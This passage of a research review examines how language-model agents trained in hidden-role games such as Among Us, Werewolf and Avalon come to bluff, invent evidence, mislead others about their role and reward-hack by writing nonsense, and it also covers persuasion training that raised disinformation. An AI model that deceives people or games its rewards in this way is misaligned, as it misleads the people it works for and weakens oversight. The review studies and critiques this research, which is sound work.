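The original model was poor at identifying the impostor. Its accuracy was about 20%, and a version with seven billion parameters reached only 22%. In meetings, the original model often invented a wider story around the game and played a part in it.

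### Three training signals

One training signal comes from the game, which rewards agents for winning and for completing tasks. A crewmate can learn very little from these rewards about whether its messages helped, as in the earlier example of a correct vote in a lost game.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore also train crewmates to listen. Before the discussion and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The answers have no effect on the game, but they show how much probability the model gives each suspect. Training then reduces the listening loss,

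L = −log π(q | τ),

where q is a vote for the real impostor and τ is everything that the crewmate has seen, done and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20. At 0.6 the loss is 0.51, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. This is supervised learning rather than trial and error, because the researchers supply the right answer.

There is no right answer for what a crewmate should say, so speaking needs a reward. Sarkar and colleagues add up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real impostor,

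Bₜ = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ),

and reward the crewmate who has just spoken with the change in this sum since the previous survey,

rₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ′.

They call these probabilities beliefs, although their poster describes them more cautiously as a "proxy" for belief.

Suppose Red is the impostor and has killed Yellow. Blue has good reason to suspect Red, while Green and White have seen nothing useful. In the meeting, Blue accuses Red, Red accuses Blue, and Green then says it saw Red leave the room where the body was. The table gives invented probabilities that each crewmate would vote for Red.

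| | At the start | After Blue's accusation | After Red's reply | After Green's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Change | | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

Blue earns 0.5 for its accusation immediately, even if the group later votes out the wrong player. Repeating the accusation would earn nothing more unless it moved someone's vote further. The impostor's reward is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so Red earns 0.4 for its reply.

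The listening loss and the speaking reward depend on each other. Blue's reward would be mostly noise if Green and White reacted to messages at random, and players would learn little from listening if nobody said anything informative.

Sarkar and colleagues also train the model to predict its next observation, mainly to keep its memory and language intact. They keep one of the four crewmates fixed as a copy that has had only the listening training, because crewmates that all learned together sometimes settled on private conventions, such as staying silent and voting out whoever spoke.

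### What each signal added

The main comparison uses a two-by-two grid of rooms, four tasks per crewmate and an impostor that has had only the listening training. The original models won fewer than 20% of these games. Models trained on the game's own rewards won far more often, and adding both the listening loss and the speaking reward roughly doubled their win rate. The methods generally ranked in the same order in other layouts and with different numbers of tasks and players.

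Most of the improvement came from listening, which meant training the model to identify impostors. A model trained only on this, and never on which actions or messages were useful, was an effective player. Its accuracy was 62%, and the seven-billion-parameter version reached 65%. During this training the players moved at random and the original model wrote the messages, so the model probably learned to interpret what a crewmate had seen much more than what others said.

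Combining the listening loss with the game's rewards raised the win rate sharply, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues note that crewmates without the speaking reward already wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so they still benefited from discussion.

It is hard to say how much of this small gain came from the speaking reward. To keep training stable, the researchers weighted the listening loss at 3.0 in the full version and 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward. The two versions therefore also differ in how strongly they are trained to listen, and each was trained only three times.

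Zhang and colleagues later found that larger models also learn to infer other players' teams fairly reliably. Training a seven-billion-parameter model to do this from partial Avalon transcripts raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. Training on wins and losses alone gave unsteady results across six hidden-role games.

### Impostors that adapt

A crewmate strategy that beats a fixed impostor may fail once the impostor adapts to it, as the passwords in RLupus probably would. Sarkar and colleagues tested this by training crewmates and impostors in turn against earlier versions of each other. At each stage they measured the crewmates' win rate against an impostor trained specifically to beat them, and the win rate of crewmates trained specifically to beat that impostor. A large gap between the two would mean the crewmates' strategy was easy to exploit.

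The gap closed after a few rounds, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the seed. Even the crewmates from the first round, which had never played against an impostor that learned from them, still performed fairly well.

If three crewmates and an impostor drew lots at their first meeting to decide whom to eject, they would eject the impostor a quarter of the time. If they ejected a crewmate instead, the impostor would win with the next killing unless the crewmates finished their tasks first. The trained crewmates did far better than this, but Sarkar and colleagues don't separate wins by vote from wins by task, and they report no test in which the trained crewmates played without speaking. We therefore can't tell from the win rate how much the discussion contributed.

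All the impostors also started from the same small language model and learned by the same method. The crewmates withstood the best impostors this method produced, but a person or a stronger model might still fool them.

### What the players say

The trained crewmates talk much more directly than the original model. In one sample game, two crewmates each say that Player Green is the impostor. Green replies "Shut Up!", then says its strategy is to kill or eject impostors, and the group votes it out. Crewmates also cite what they have seen. One might say that Green is leaving the room where the body lies, which suggests that Green was fleeing the killing.

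Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote to eject that player. In a game on their project page, Player 2 says that neither Player 4 nor Player 0 is the impostor, then votes to eject Player 4. The researchers take this to mean that even a favourable mention raises suspicion. But another crewmate had already accused Player 4 in the first message of the meeting, and Player 2 did not vote to eject Player 0, whom it had also cleared. The earlier accusation explains the vote at least as well.

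The impostors' imitations of crewmates' accusations can be as simple as repeating a mistaken one. In one game, Player Pink, a crewmate, opens the meeting by saying it suspects Player Red, who is innocent. The impostor, Player Purple, immediately agrees that it is Red and says so again on its second turn. Red replies that it thinks it saw Purple leaving a room. The vote splits three ways, so nobody leaves the game.

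In another game, the remaining players are the impostor, Pink, and two crewmates, Orange and Purple. Pink says Orange is the likely impostor, and the group votes Orange out two to one. Sarkar and colleagues describe this as Pink convincing the other crewmate. But Purple had said it believed Pink was the impostor, and later that Pink had killed Orange, who was still alive. If Purple did vote for Orange, its vote contradicted its statements. The transcript can't show whether Pink changed Purple's mind, but the surveys taken between messages could.

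Crewmates tend to go along with others' claims, so they can vote the same way without any lasting alliance. Such a vote is not a coalition in the sense used here, because the messages alone can explain the agreement.

### Crewmates who invent evidence

The crewmates also lie, even when they accuse the right player. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the crewmates often "make up evidence" and say whatever will persuade enough of the others to eject the real impostor. The paper gives no count of how often this happens.

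In one sample game, Player Yellow has found the body of Player Purple. Player Green first says it doesn't know anything. On its next turn, Green says that the body is in a different room and that Player Red killed Player Blue. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says it believes Red is the impostor, but doesn't correct Green. Red is the impostor, and the group votes it out.

The speaking reward gives crewmates no reason to avoid such statements. In the invented meeting above, Green earned 0.3 for saying that it had seen Red leave the room, although it had seen nothing useful. A true report that moved White's vote by the same amount would have earned the same reward.

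The listening loss would not necessarily correct this by teaching crewmates to ignore unreliable speakers, because it trains them only to identify the impostor. If players who claim to have seen Red leaving are usually right that Red is guilty, believing the accusation reduces the loss, whether or not anyone saw Red leave. So "I saw Red leaving" could gradually come to mean little more than "I suspect Red".

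A crewmate's invented sighting of the real impostor can still count as a bluff under the definition used here, because it can give listeners a false belief about what the speaker knows. It is an unusual bluff because it also gives them a more accurate belief about who the impostor is and helps them win. This makes it harder to find the hidden team by looking for false statements. A detector trained on these games would have to distinguish an impostor's lie from a crewmate's exaggeration, and the two could look identical in a single transcript.

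Some of the invented evidence may be error. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their small models fail to recall events precisely or whether the problem would persist in larger ones. Green's claim that a living player was dead looks more like confusion than an attempt to persuade. Much larger models also appear to make similar mistakes without any reward for persuasion. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checked the statements of three leading models in a game like Among Us against the game logs and found that 15.1% of crewmates' checkable claims about locations and sightings were false.

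Sarkar and colleagues note that training the model to predict its next observation also made its messages resemble observations. A model that has learned to write plausible lines about players leaving rooms may produce them in a meeting even when nobody left. The speaking reward would then reinforce the ones that worked.

Rewarding language models for persuasion can increase falsehoods outside games too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In their election scenario, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. Sarkar and colleagues say their own crewmates' behaviour could be dangerous outside the game and recommend more work on training for truthfulness.

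The crewmates' reward at least ties persuasion to the correct answer, since a crewmate loses reward if its message draws suspicion away from the real impostor. A later method, in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), rewards persuasion without regard to the correct answer. A language model lists three replies that a speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. The researchers then train a second model to rewrite the speaker's message to make the welcome replies more likely and the unwelcome ones less likely. If the speaker suspects the wrong player, the method can reward persuading others of the same mistake.

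### How much of this is emergent?

Sarkar and colleagues describe direct accusation and the use of evidence as emergent behaviour. The crewmates learned without examples of good discussions in this game, but the speaking reward almost directly rewards accusation, because the easiest way to move votes towards a player is usually to name that player.

Listeners may respond to accusations this way before any training on the game. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 openly available language models read Werewolf games from a villager's point of view. The models rated how suspicious they found certain players, then read a message casting suspicion on someone and reported how much it had changed their view, on a scale from −3 to +3. A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 when it came from a villager and 0.74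 when it came from a player secretly on the werewolf side. If RWKV reacted similarly, the speaking reward would have favoured accusations from the start, and the crewmates would mainly have had to learn whom to accuse.

The version without the speaking reward provides better evidence of emergence. Its crewmates often shared their suspicions even though no reward measured the effect of their messages. They had learned to identify the impostor, and winning gave them an indirect reason to share what they knew. However, they started from a language model trained on a great deal of human conversation, in which people often voice their suspicions.

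Impostors may counter-accuse for several reasons. The reversed reward encourages it, and Yang and colleagues found that accusing someone tended to make the accuser look less suspicious, even when the accuser was on the werewolf side. But impostors with no training in the role counter-accused too, though less often, perhaps by copying earlier speakers. Training seems to have made counter-accusation more common, but the increase can't be measured without figures for how often each version did it.

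Comparing trained and untrained impostors who speak first could separate copying from strategy, because they have no earlier accusation in the meeting to imitate. If the trained impostors accused crewmates much more often, copying within the meeting could not explain the difference.

Invented evidence fits the definition of emergence better in one respect, because nobody intended to reward false statements. It is hard to tell, however, whether the crewmates learned to invent evidence or merely never learned to avoid it. The game log records who was in each room, so researchers could count false sightings by the original model, by crewmates trained without the speaking reward and by crewmates trained with it, using the same listening weight for both trained groups. If crewmates learned to fabricate from the speaking reward, false sightings should be more common among those trained with it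 and should mostly name the player the speaker already suspects. Memory errors would be more likely to name the wrong player or room in ways that don't help the speaker's case.

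## Werewolf agents trained on wins and losses

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded their Among Us players for every message that changed a vote. Most Werewolf research has instead rewarded agents mainly for the result of the game and left them to learn which statements help them win. An early system of this kind produced the false Seer claim.

### Choosing among a language model's suggestions

Before an agent in the 2023 system acts, its language model (GPT-3.5) predicts every other player's role and rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10. It labels statements from players rated above 6 as potential truths and the rest as potential deceptions. It then proposes three actions, and the trained network chooses one. In each training game, the current version of that network played four seats, and older copies or language-model agents with fixed playing styles played the other three.

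Xu and colleagues wanted the network to correct habits such as killing player_0 on the first night. After training, the agents chose victims almost uniformly, though they had little to gain in reward from being unpredictable. The game deals roles at random, so when player_0 is not a Werewolf, they are the Doctor one time in five. If Doctors protect themselves, a Werewolf that always attacks player_0 is therefore blocked no more often than one that picks victims at random. The habit hurts Werewolves only if Doctors tend to protect player_0, as some of the language-model Doctors in training may have done.

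The prompt asks for three different candidates, and the training algorithm includes a small bonus for varied choices. Both features could have evened out the network's choices anyway. Comparing the trained network with a random pick from the same three candidates would show how much it had learned.

The Doctor's choice on the first night is better evidence of learning. Xu and colleagues argue that Doctors should protect themselves that night, since anyone else might be a Werewolf. The language model alone protected somebody else 38% of the time, while the trained agent protected itself 94% of the time. A bonus for variety would have made its choices more varied.

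Training also changed how villagers voted when two players claimed to be the Seer. At least one must be lying, but the language model alone abstained 69% of the time, which makes it easier for the Werewolves to control the vote. Trained villagers abstained far less and, according to Xu and colleagues, learned to vote out the impostor. They earned one point for voting against a Werewolf and lost one for voting against an innocent player, so guessing between the two claimants would have gained nothing on average from this reward.

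A trained agent could still back the wrong Seer. In one game with six humans, the agent was the Doctor, and the real Seer announced that player_0 was a Werewolf. The other Werewolf, player_4, then claimed to be the Seer and said that a check had cleared the agent. The agent immediately sided with player_4 and protected them the next night, when player_4 was the only Werewolf left and so the only player in no danger. One human villager remarked that the two seemed to be on the same side "or just stupid". Someone looking for coalitions in the transcript might also have thought they were on the same side. Over many such games, however, the agent won 52% of the time, the same as a human in its seat.

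It is unclear how much the training improved what the agents said. The table shows win rates against fully trained opponents, with margins of three to five percentage points.

| Who chooses the action | As the village | As Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network chooses everything | 30% | 70% |
| Language model chooses statements, network chooses the rest | 28% | 66% |
| Language model chooses everything | 22% | 61% |

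Letting the network choose the statements added four points to the Werewolves' win rate and two to the village's, both within the margins of error. Xu and colleagues suggest that Werewolves benefit more because they have to invent a convincing story, but the differences are too small to confirm this. Having a discussion mattered much more. When the village's agents stayed silent, they won 6% of games, slightly less than the roughly 8% that random voting would give.

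### Names, seats and speaking order

Other arbitrary details also sway language models. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a four-player Mafia in which untrained models played as Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. The game assigned roles at random, so names should not have mattered, yet Bob had the highest win rate, at 56.0%, and Diana the lowest, at 53.8%. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about one point between the best and worst of four names.

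Speaking last made a bigger difference. Mafiosi won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall, and detectives gained about seven points.

The agent made its false Seer claim as the last speaker, and it may have done so because nobody could reply. However, players in Xu and colleagues' game always speak in numerical order, and the network receives the player's number as an input. It could therefore have learned only that high-numbered Werewolves benefit from claiming to be the Seer. The language model's private reasoning mentioned speaking last, but the network made the choice. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by shuffling the speaking order while keeping the players' numbers.

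Biases can also make players look like allies. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that agents playing a word game about finding a spy tended to vote for players who had spoken early. They also chose the first option on the ballot 43.4% of the time and the second 6.6%. Two villagers with the same habit and the same ballot would often vote together without any coalition. Giving each player a differently ordered ballot would remove this source of agreement.

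Agents sometimes argue from their biases. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) quotes a Werewolf agent that doubted player_5 was a Werewolf partly because player_5 was female and the Werewolves were male.

### Solving a smaller game

A network that only chooses among suggestions can't help much if all the suggestions are poor. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore train the language model itself, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their method, latent space policy optimisation, replaces the endless variety of possible sentences with a short list of strategies.

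The model first plays 1,000 games against itself. Another model turns each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts similar statements into groups. In the first round, it forms three groups for Werewolves and two for each other role. The researchers then treat these groups as the only things a player can say, which makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimisation, the method DeepRole uses.

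Xu and colleagues then fine-tune the model. It had proposed three statements at each turn in the recorded games, and the training makes it more likely to produce the ones whose group did better in the smaller game. The researchers write that they prefer statements with lower regret, but by their formula these would be the worse ones, so this is presumably a slip. The retrained model then plays another 1,000 games, and the process repeats.

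In the first round, Werewolves hid their role or posed as ordinary villagers in most of their statements. In a smaller group of statements they claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor, and in a third group they gave themselves away as Werewolves. These confessions disappeared in later rounds. Werewolves posing as the Seer now invented results for their night-time checks, and in another group of statements Werewolves defended a teammate while shifting suspicion to someone else.

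The Seer's play also changed. At first it either hid its role or revealed it and shared what it knew. Later it either directly accused Werewolves it had found or stayed hidden while steering the discussion to protect players it had cleared. By the last round it also asked all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

The table shows how the agents did at each stage, over 100 games against agents from the final round.

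| Round | Groups of Werewolf statements | Werewolves identify the Seer | Werewolves identify the Doctor | Werewolves win | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 61% | 49% | 54% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 68% | 59% | 63% | 23% |
| 3 | 5 | 73% | 67% | 73% | 27% |

The researchers added one group per role in every round, and the clustering algorithm always produces as many groups as they request, so the growing number of groups is not evidence that the agents' repertoire grew. The disappearance of the confessions is more convincing evidence of a change, since extra groups should make a rare kind of statement easier to pick out. Xu and colleagues describe the bluffs but don't report how often each occurred, so a new group could reflect a new tactic or a finer division of an old one.

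The Werewolves' improvement from 54% to 73% is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, while the village's nine-point gain could be. Bluffing may not explain the Werewolves' gain, because they also became better at working out who the Seer and Doctor were, which would help them choose whom to kill even if their speeches had no effect.

This system, too, rewards more than winning. Players gain 300 points for a win and lose 300 for a loss, but they also gain five for each round they survive and lose ten if the group votes them out. Avoiding suspicion therefore improves a player's score slightly even in a lost game.

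Researchers now use both systems as baselines for newer agents, such as *CaM-Wolf* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning of a 72-billion-parameter model.

### One model in every seat

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present OMAR, a method in which a single language model plays every seat at once, with a different description of its role in each. OMAR drops the separate network and the list of strategies. For Werewolf they use Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. All living players speak simultaneously and see one another's messages at the next turn, so nobody can exploit speaking last.

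Winners receive a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated in an earlier round, and losers receive 0. This gives players a small but direct incentive to stay alive, and so to avoid suspicion.

The training algorithm spreads this reward over a long conversation by estimating how much each turn improved the player's prospects, then dividing that credit among the turn's tokens.

### Why nonsense can win

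The training easily broke down. Models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages or copied other players, and still received rewards. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted.

Werewolf is especially prone to this breakdown into nonsense because it is a zero-sum game, in which one side's win is always the other's loss. If every player starts repeating the instructions, the discussion becomes useless and the votes are close to random, but one side still wins, and the algorithm gives its players credit for what they wrote. The losers wrote the same nonsense and got no credit, so the two effects may roughly cancel out over many games. Even then, nothing trains the model to return to sensible conversation. A model that stopped making sense would start to lose against a fixed, competent opponent, but in self-play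 its opponent gets worse at the same time.

Jiang and colleagues tried three remedies. They first trained the model to imitate games between human experts. During reinforcement learning, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 check whether each message was natural for a player, showed at least some reasoning, followed the right format and avoided common kinds of nonsense. A message that failed got no credit, even if the player's side won. They also stopped training when too many messages failed or the model's choices became steadily more random. They report that training produced little of value without these measures.

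The expert games came from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who faced the same credit-assignment problem in *Multi-agent KTO*. They tried two ways of labelling a model's moves as good or bad examples for further training. One labelled every move by a winner as good and every move by a loser as bad. The other judged each step separately, for instance by whether villagers voted for a Werewolf or whether a statement contradicted the facts. Models trained on the step-by-step judgements won 54.5% of their games on average. Those trained on results alone won 45.8%, no better than the 49.6% they had won after only imitating people.

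Ye and colleagues warn that self-play can also make strategies rigid. They describe a model that played well when two players claimed to be the Seer but much worse when only one or more than three did. A model trained on varied opponents won 53.4% of its games, compared with 48.3% for one trained only against itself.

### Did OMAR learn to hide?

The Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model. Jiang and colleagues don't specify the opponents, but they say they used the same evaluation set-up as in their other experiment, where the trained model faced the original one. The villagers therefore probably ran on the original model, in which case the 17-point gain includes whatever the trained model learned by imitating experts. They don't report a corresponding figure for the village, although the same model learned to play both sides.

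They also report several kinds of social behaviour. In one example, a Werewolf poses as the Seer. In another, a Werewolf compares two players' claims and endorses its secret teammate's. The first two columns of figures below show how often each behaviour appeared among players who were eliminated and players who survived to the end.

| Behaviour | Eliminated | Survived | Expected with twice as many turns |
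|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves conceal their identity | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| Werewolves manipulate the vote | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Werewolves support one another | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| Villagers protect special roles | 14% | 32% | 26% |
| Villagers recognise deception | 34% | 51% | 56% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence helps players survive and win. But survivors also have more turns in which to show a behaviour. Suppose a fraction s of eliminated players showed it at least once. If survivors were no more inclined to do so on any given turn but had twice as many turns, the expected fraction among them would be

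1 − (1 − s)².

The last column gives the results of this calculation, which are close to the real figures for concealment and vote manipulation and higher than the real figure for mutual support. Extra turns alone could therefore explain most of the table, if the percentages count players who showed a behaviour at least once. But Jiang and colleagues call the percentages shares of "interactions", which might mean single turns. In that case, living longer would not inflate them in this way.

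The comparison also mixes up behaviour and results. Under the usual rules, the village wins only when every Werewolf is gone, so all surviving Werewolves come from games their side won. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a Werewolf exposed by the Seer on the first day has little chance to conceal anything afterwards, however skilled it is.

Jiang and colleagues do not say who or what labelled the behaviours in the table. They state elsewhere that GPT-5-Chat judged all their evaluations, so it probably labelled these behaviours too. They report no check against human labels. If the judge could see that the group had voted a Werewolf out, it might have been less likely to conclude that the player had hidden well.

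Most importantly, both columns describe the same trained model. Jiang and colleagues say the model increasingly concealed its identity as Werewolf, but they give no rates from before training, so the table can't show that reinforcement learning taught it to do so.

The agents may instead have learned to bluff by imitation. Ye and colleagues collected 331 training games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their actions, speeches and votes. Training a model to imitate these games exposes it to many examples of Werewolves pretending to be villagers or the Seer before it receives any reward. GPT-5's check for natural messages could then have preserved this behavior, since a Werewolf who openly admits its role is unlikely to sound natural.

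In Ye and colleagues' tests, much of the improvement came from imitation. They asked models to judge which side each player was on in human games kept out of the training data. A 72-billion-parameter model was right 63.9% of the time at first, 79.3% after imitating the experts and 78.4% after further training through play. Its votes were correct 66.5% of the time at first, 71.1% after imitation and 73.8% after play. These figures measure detection, so imitation and play might contribute differently to bluffing.

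To test bluffing, Ye and colleagues had Werewolves from the two later training stages play against the same GPT-4o villagers and counted the villagers' mistakes, such as poisoning an innocent player or protecting a Werewolf. The villagers did worse on every measure against the model with the extra training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of survivors because it compares training stages and measures the effect on opponents. However, the training had treated speeches by players who were voted out as bad examples, so it directly taught the model to avoid suspicion.

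Jiang and colleagues could run a similar test on OMAR by having the original model, the imitation-only model and the final model play Werewolf against the same villagers. Counting only first-day speeches would give every player the same number of turns. If the final model concealed its role more often than the imitation-only one, and the villagers suspected it less as a result, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

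## Experiments that reward deception or influence directly

Researchers can compare stages of training to see when a behaviour appeared, but to find out which reward produced it, they have to change the reward and train again. Aitchison and colleagues rewarded some agents in a game without language for misleading others about their role. Zhang and colleagues trained language models, first rewarding only wins and then rewarding particular kinds of influence over other players.

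### Rescue the General

In the main version of *Rescue the General*, one red, one green and four blue soldiers move around a map of 32 by 32 squares. The blue team has to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. Blue soldiers know which direction the general is in but not who their teammates are. The red soldier has to find and shoot the general. Green is neutral and earns a point for each tree it harvests. Red can see the role of any soldier in view, while the others see only a colour that distinguishes individual soldiers. Since soldiers can only move and shoot, red can hide its role only by behaving like blue or green.

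Red gets 10 points for killing the general, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gets 5 if time runs out. Blue's scores are the reverse, plus small rewards for reaching the general and moving him towards the edge. In half the training games, the researchers removed a player from a randomly chosen team before the start. Without this handicap, one team sometimes dominated and the other stopped improving.

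### A reward for being misread

The deception bonus depends on how an observer would interpret each action. Suppose a blue soldier has seen nothing yet. The other five soldiers are one red, one green and three blue, so the observer believes that any one of them is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. When a soldier takes action a, the observer's belief in that soldier's true role is multiplied by

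ρ = π\*(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z),

where π\*(a) is the probability that a soldier with the true role would take the action, π_z(a) is the same probability for role z, and P(z) is the observer's belief in role z beforehand. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the true role seem less likely and negative when it makes it seem more likely.

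The table works through three invented actions by the red soldier.

| Probability of the action if red, green, blue | ρ | Bonus | Belief in red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.7 | −1.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.7 | 0.10 |

The first action might be running straight at the general, and the third might be walking up to a tree. After the third action, the observer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the soldier being green.

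If observers really update their beliefs this way, the bonuses from one observer over a game sum (ignoring discounting) to log(P₀ / P₁), where P₀ is the observer's first belief that the soldier is red and P₁ is the last. Red therefore gains nothing by repeatedly raising and lowering suspicion, and it can earn almost nothing from an observer who is already certain. The bonus resembles the reward that Sarkar and colleagues gave impostors for lowering crewmates' belief in the right answer. But this bonus is logarithmic, so cutting a belief from 0.02 to 0.01 earns as much as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1, and red can earn a good deal by reducing suspicions too slight to affect anyone's actions.

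Red has to estimate what blue believes. It also has to estimate what blue thinks a red soldier would do in red's position, which depends on what blue thinks red has seen. Shooting towards the general gives red away if blue knows red can see him, but much less if blue doesn't. A separate part of each agent's network learns these estimates during training, using the other agents' actual predictions as the right answers. The researchers discard this part after training, so the finished agent has no explicit model of what others believe.

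### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues did four training runs in which red received the bonus and four in which nobody did. The agents were otherwise the same. The bonus made up roughly a quarter of red's reward. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
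| Red's score | −7.21 ± 0.58 | −8.71 ± 0.04 |

The researchers calculate that a blue player using only head counts would score 0.659 on the first measure. They conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

The figures don't establish this. The two intervals for blue overlap, although, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. The better check is on the difference itself, which is 0.09 with a margin of

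√(0.08² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.11,

so it could be zero. Both intervals also contain 0.659.

It is unclear how the researchers arrived at 0.659. In a full game, a blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would give probability 1 to its own role, 0.6 to each of its three teammates' roles, and 0.2 each to red's and green's. The researchers use geometric averages, and the geometric average of these six numbers is about 0.45. If that is the right baseline, blue learned quite a lot about the other players' roles even when red was rewarded for misleading it.

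The rise in red's score is more convincing. The gain of 1.5 points is well outside the margins, and red earned it against opponents from all eight runs, including blue players that had never met a red player with the bonus. But the difference appeared only at the end of training and was small in practice. Given the points for each outcome, red's score of −7.21 means blue still rescued the general in more than 80% of games, compared with more than 90% without the bonus.

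The bonus might also have helped red for a reason other than deception, such as by pushing it to try a wider range of moves. A third group, in which red received an equal bonus for making its role more obvious, would help rule this out. A similar bonus seemed to lower the Spy's win rate in the Avalon-like game that Sane and colleagues studied, so hiding one's role at every step is evidently not always good play.

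### Deception without the bonus

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red in this game than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. The higher score with the bonus favours the second explanation, because it suggests that red could benefit from deception but failed to learn how through ordinary training.

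Green never received the bonus either, but it became steadily more deceptive during training. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass for green, which led blue to attack green players, so green had to disguise itself to survive. If so, this would be a good example of emergent deception, because green was rewarded only for harvesting trees.

The evidence for it is indirect, though. The researchers measured green's deception by calculating the bonus it would have received, which depends on green's own estimates of what others thought. They report blue's accuracy as an average over all the players, so it can't show whether blue misjudged green. The explanation is easy to test because the software allows other team sizes. If green still learned to disguise itself in games with no red player, it could not be responding to red's imitation.

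The game also has an optional voting system that lets players call a vote to remove someone. Aitchison and colleagues left it out of the experiments because the agents never learned to use it effectively. Voting seems hard to discover from game results alone. In *Hidden Agenda*, voting became the crewmates' main way of winning only when training also taught them to predict roles, and then only in some runs.

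### Rewarding only wins in six games

Language models have already learned what a vote is and how people argue about one, so they might need less help learning hidden-role games. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained one player at a time in six such games, while fixed models controlled all the other players. The trained player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise, and its role varied from game to game.

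Besides Werewolf and Avalon, the games included One Night Werewolf, a short version with a single night and vote, and Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments that may include members of a hidden fascist team. In Spyfall, one player has to bluff about a location that everyone else knows. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, investigators use clues to look for a murderer among them. The table gives the approximate rewards the researchers report.

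| Game | Average during training | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | not reported | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | not reported | close to the start |
| Avalon | 0.25 | not reported | 0.39 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | not reported | 0.63 |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | not reported | 0.50 |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The Werewolf peak may be due to chance, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the player found useful ways of accusing or voting but did not keep them. Several of the figures (0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.88) are rounded eighths, so each point on the curves may average as few as eight games. A player that wins half its games will win at least seven out of eight about 3.5% of the time, so over a hundred rounds of training it would almost certainly have at least one such peak.

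They also describe Secret Hitler as the clearest success, because its votes and policies leave good evidence about who is on which team. But the average and final rewards are almost the same, so the player may have been winning about 60% of its games from early on. The reward in Avalon rose more, from 0.23 to 0.39, but its average of 0.25 suggests that most of the rise came late or was a temporary fluctuation.

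### Rewarding a narrower skill

Training worked better when the reward measured one skill at a time, such as identifying the hidden players. In Werewolf, a seven-billion-parameter model listed suspected Werewolves after each day of discussion. The researchers scored its lists from 0 to 1, deducting points for naming innocent players and for missing Werewolves.

Before training, the model's scores fell from 0.42 after the first day of the game to 0.34 after the third. After training, they rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The model had apparently begun to use the claims, votes and deaths that pile up during a game, which had previously made its performance worse.

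Zhang and colleagues rewarded influence directly in One Night Werewolf, using the Minion, a player who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the village fails to vote the Werewolf out. The Minion picked an innocent target and earned a reward for deflection when the other players voted for that target and not for the Werewolf.

In a second experiment, an Avalon player saw a proposed mission team and wrote one message for or against it. The other players voted once without seeing the message and again after reading it. The player's reward depended on whether the final vote went the intended way, with a bonus for how far the votes had moved.

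The table shows the gains from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. Zhang and colleagues give them as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that spare the Werewolf | Werewolf team's wins | Avalon votes that go the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
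| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

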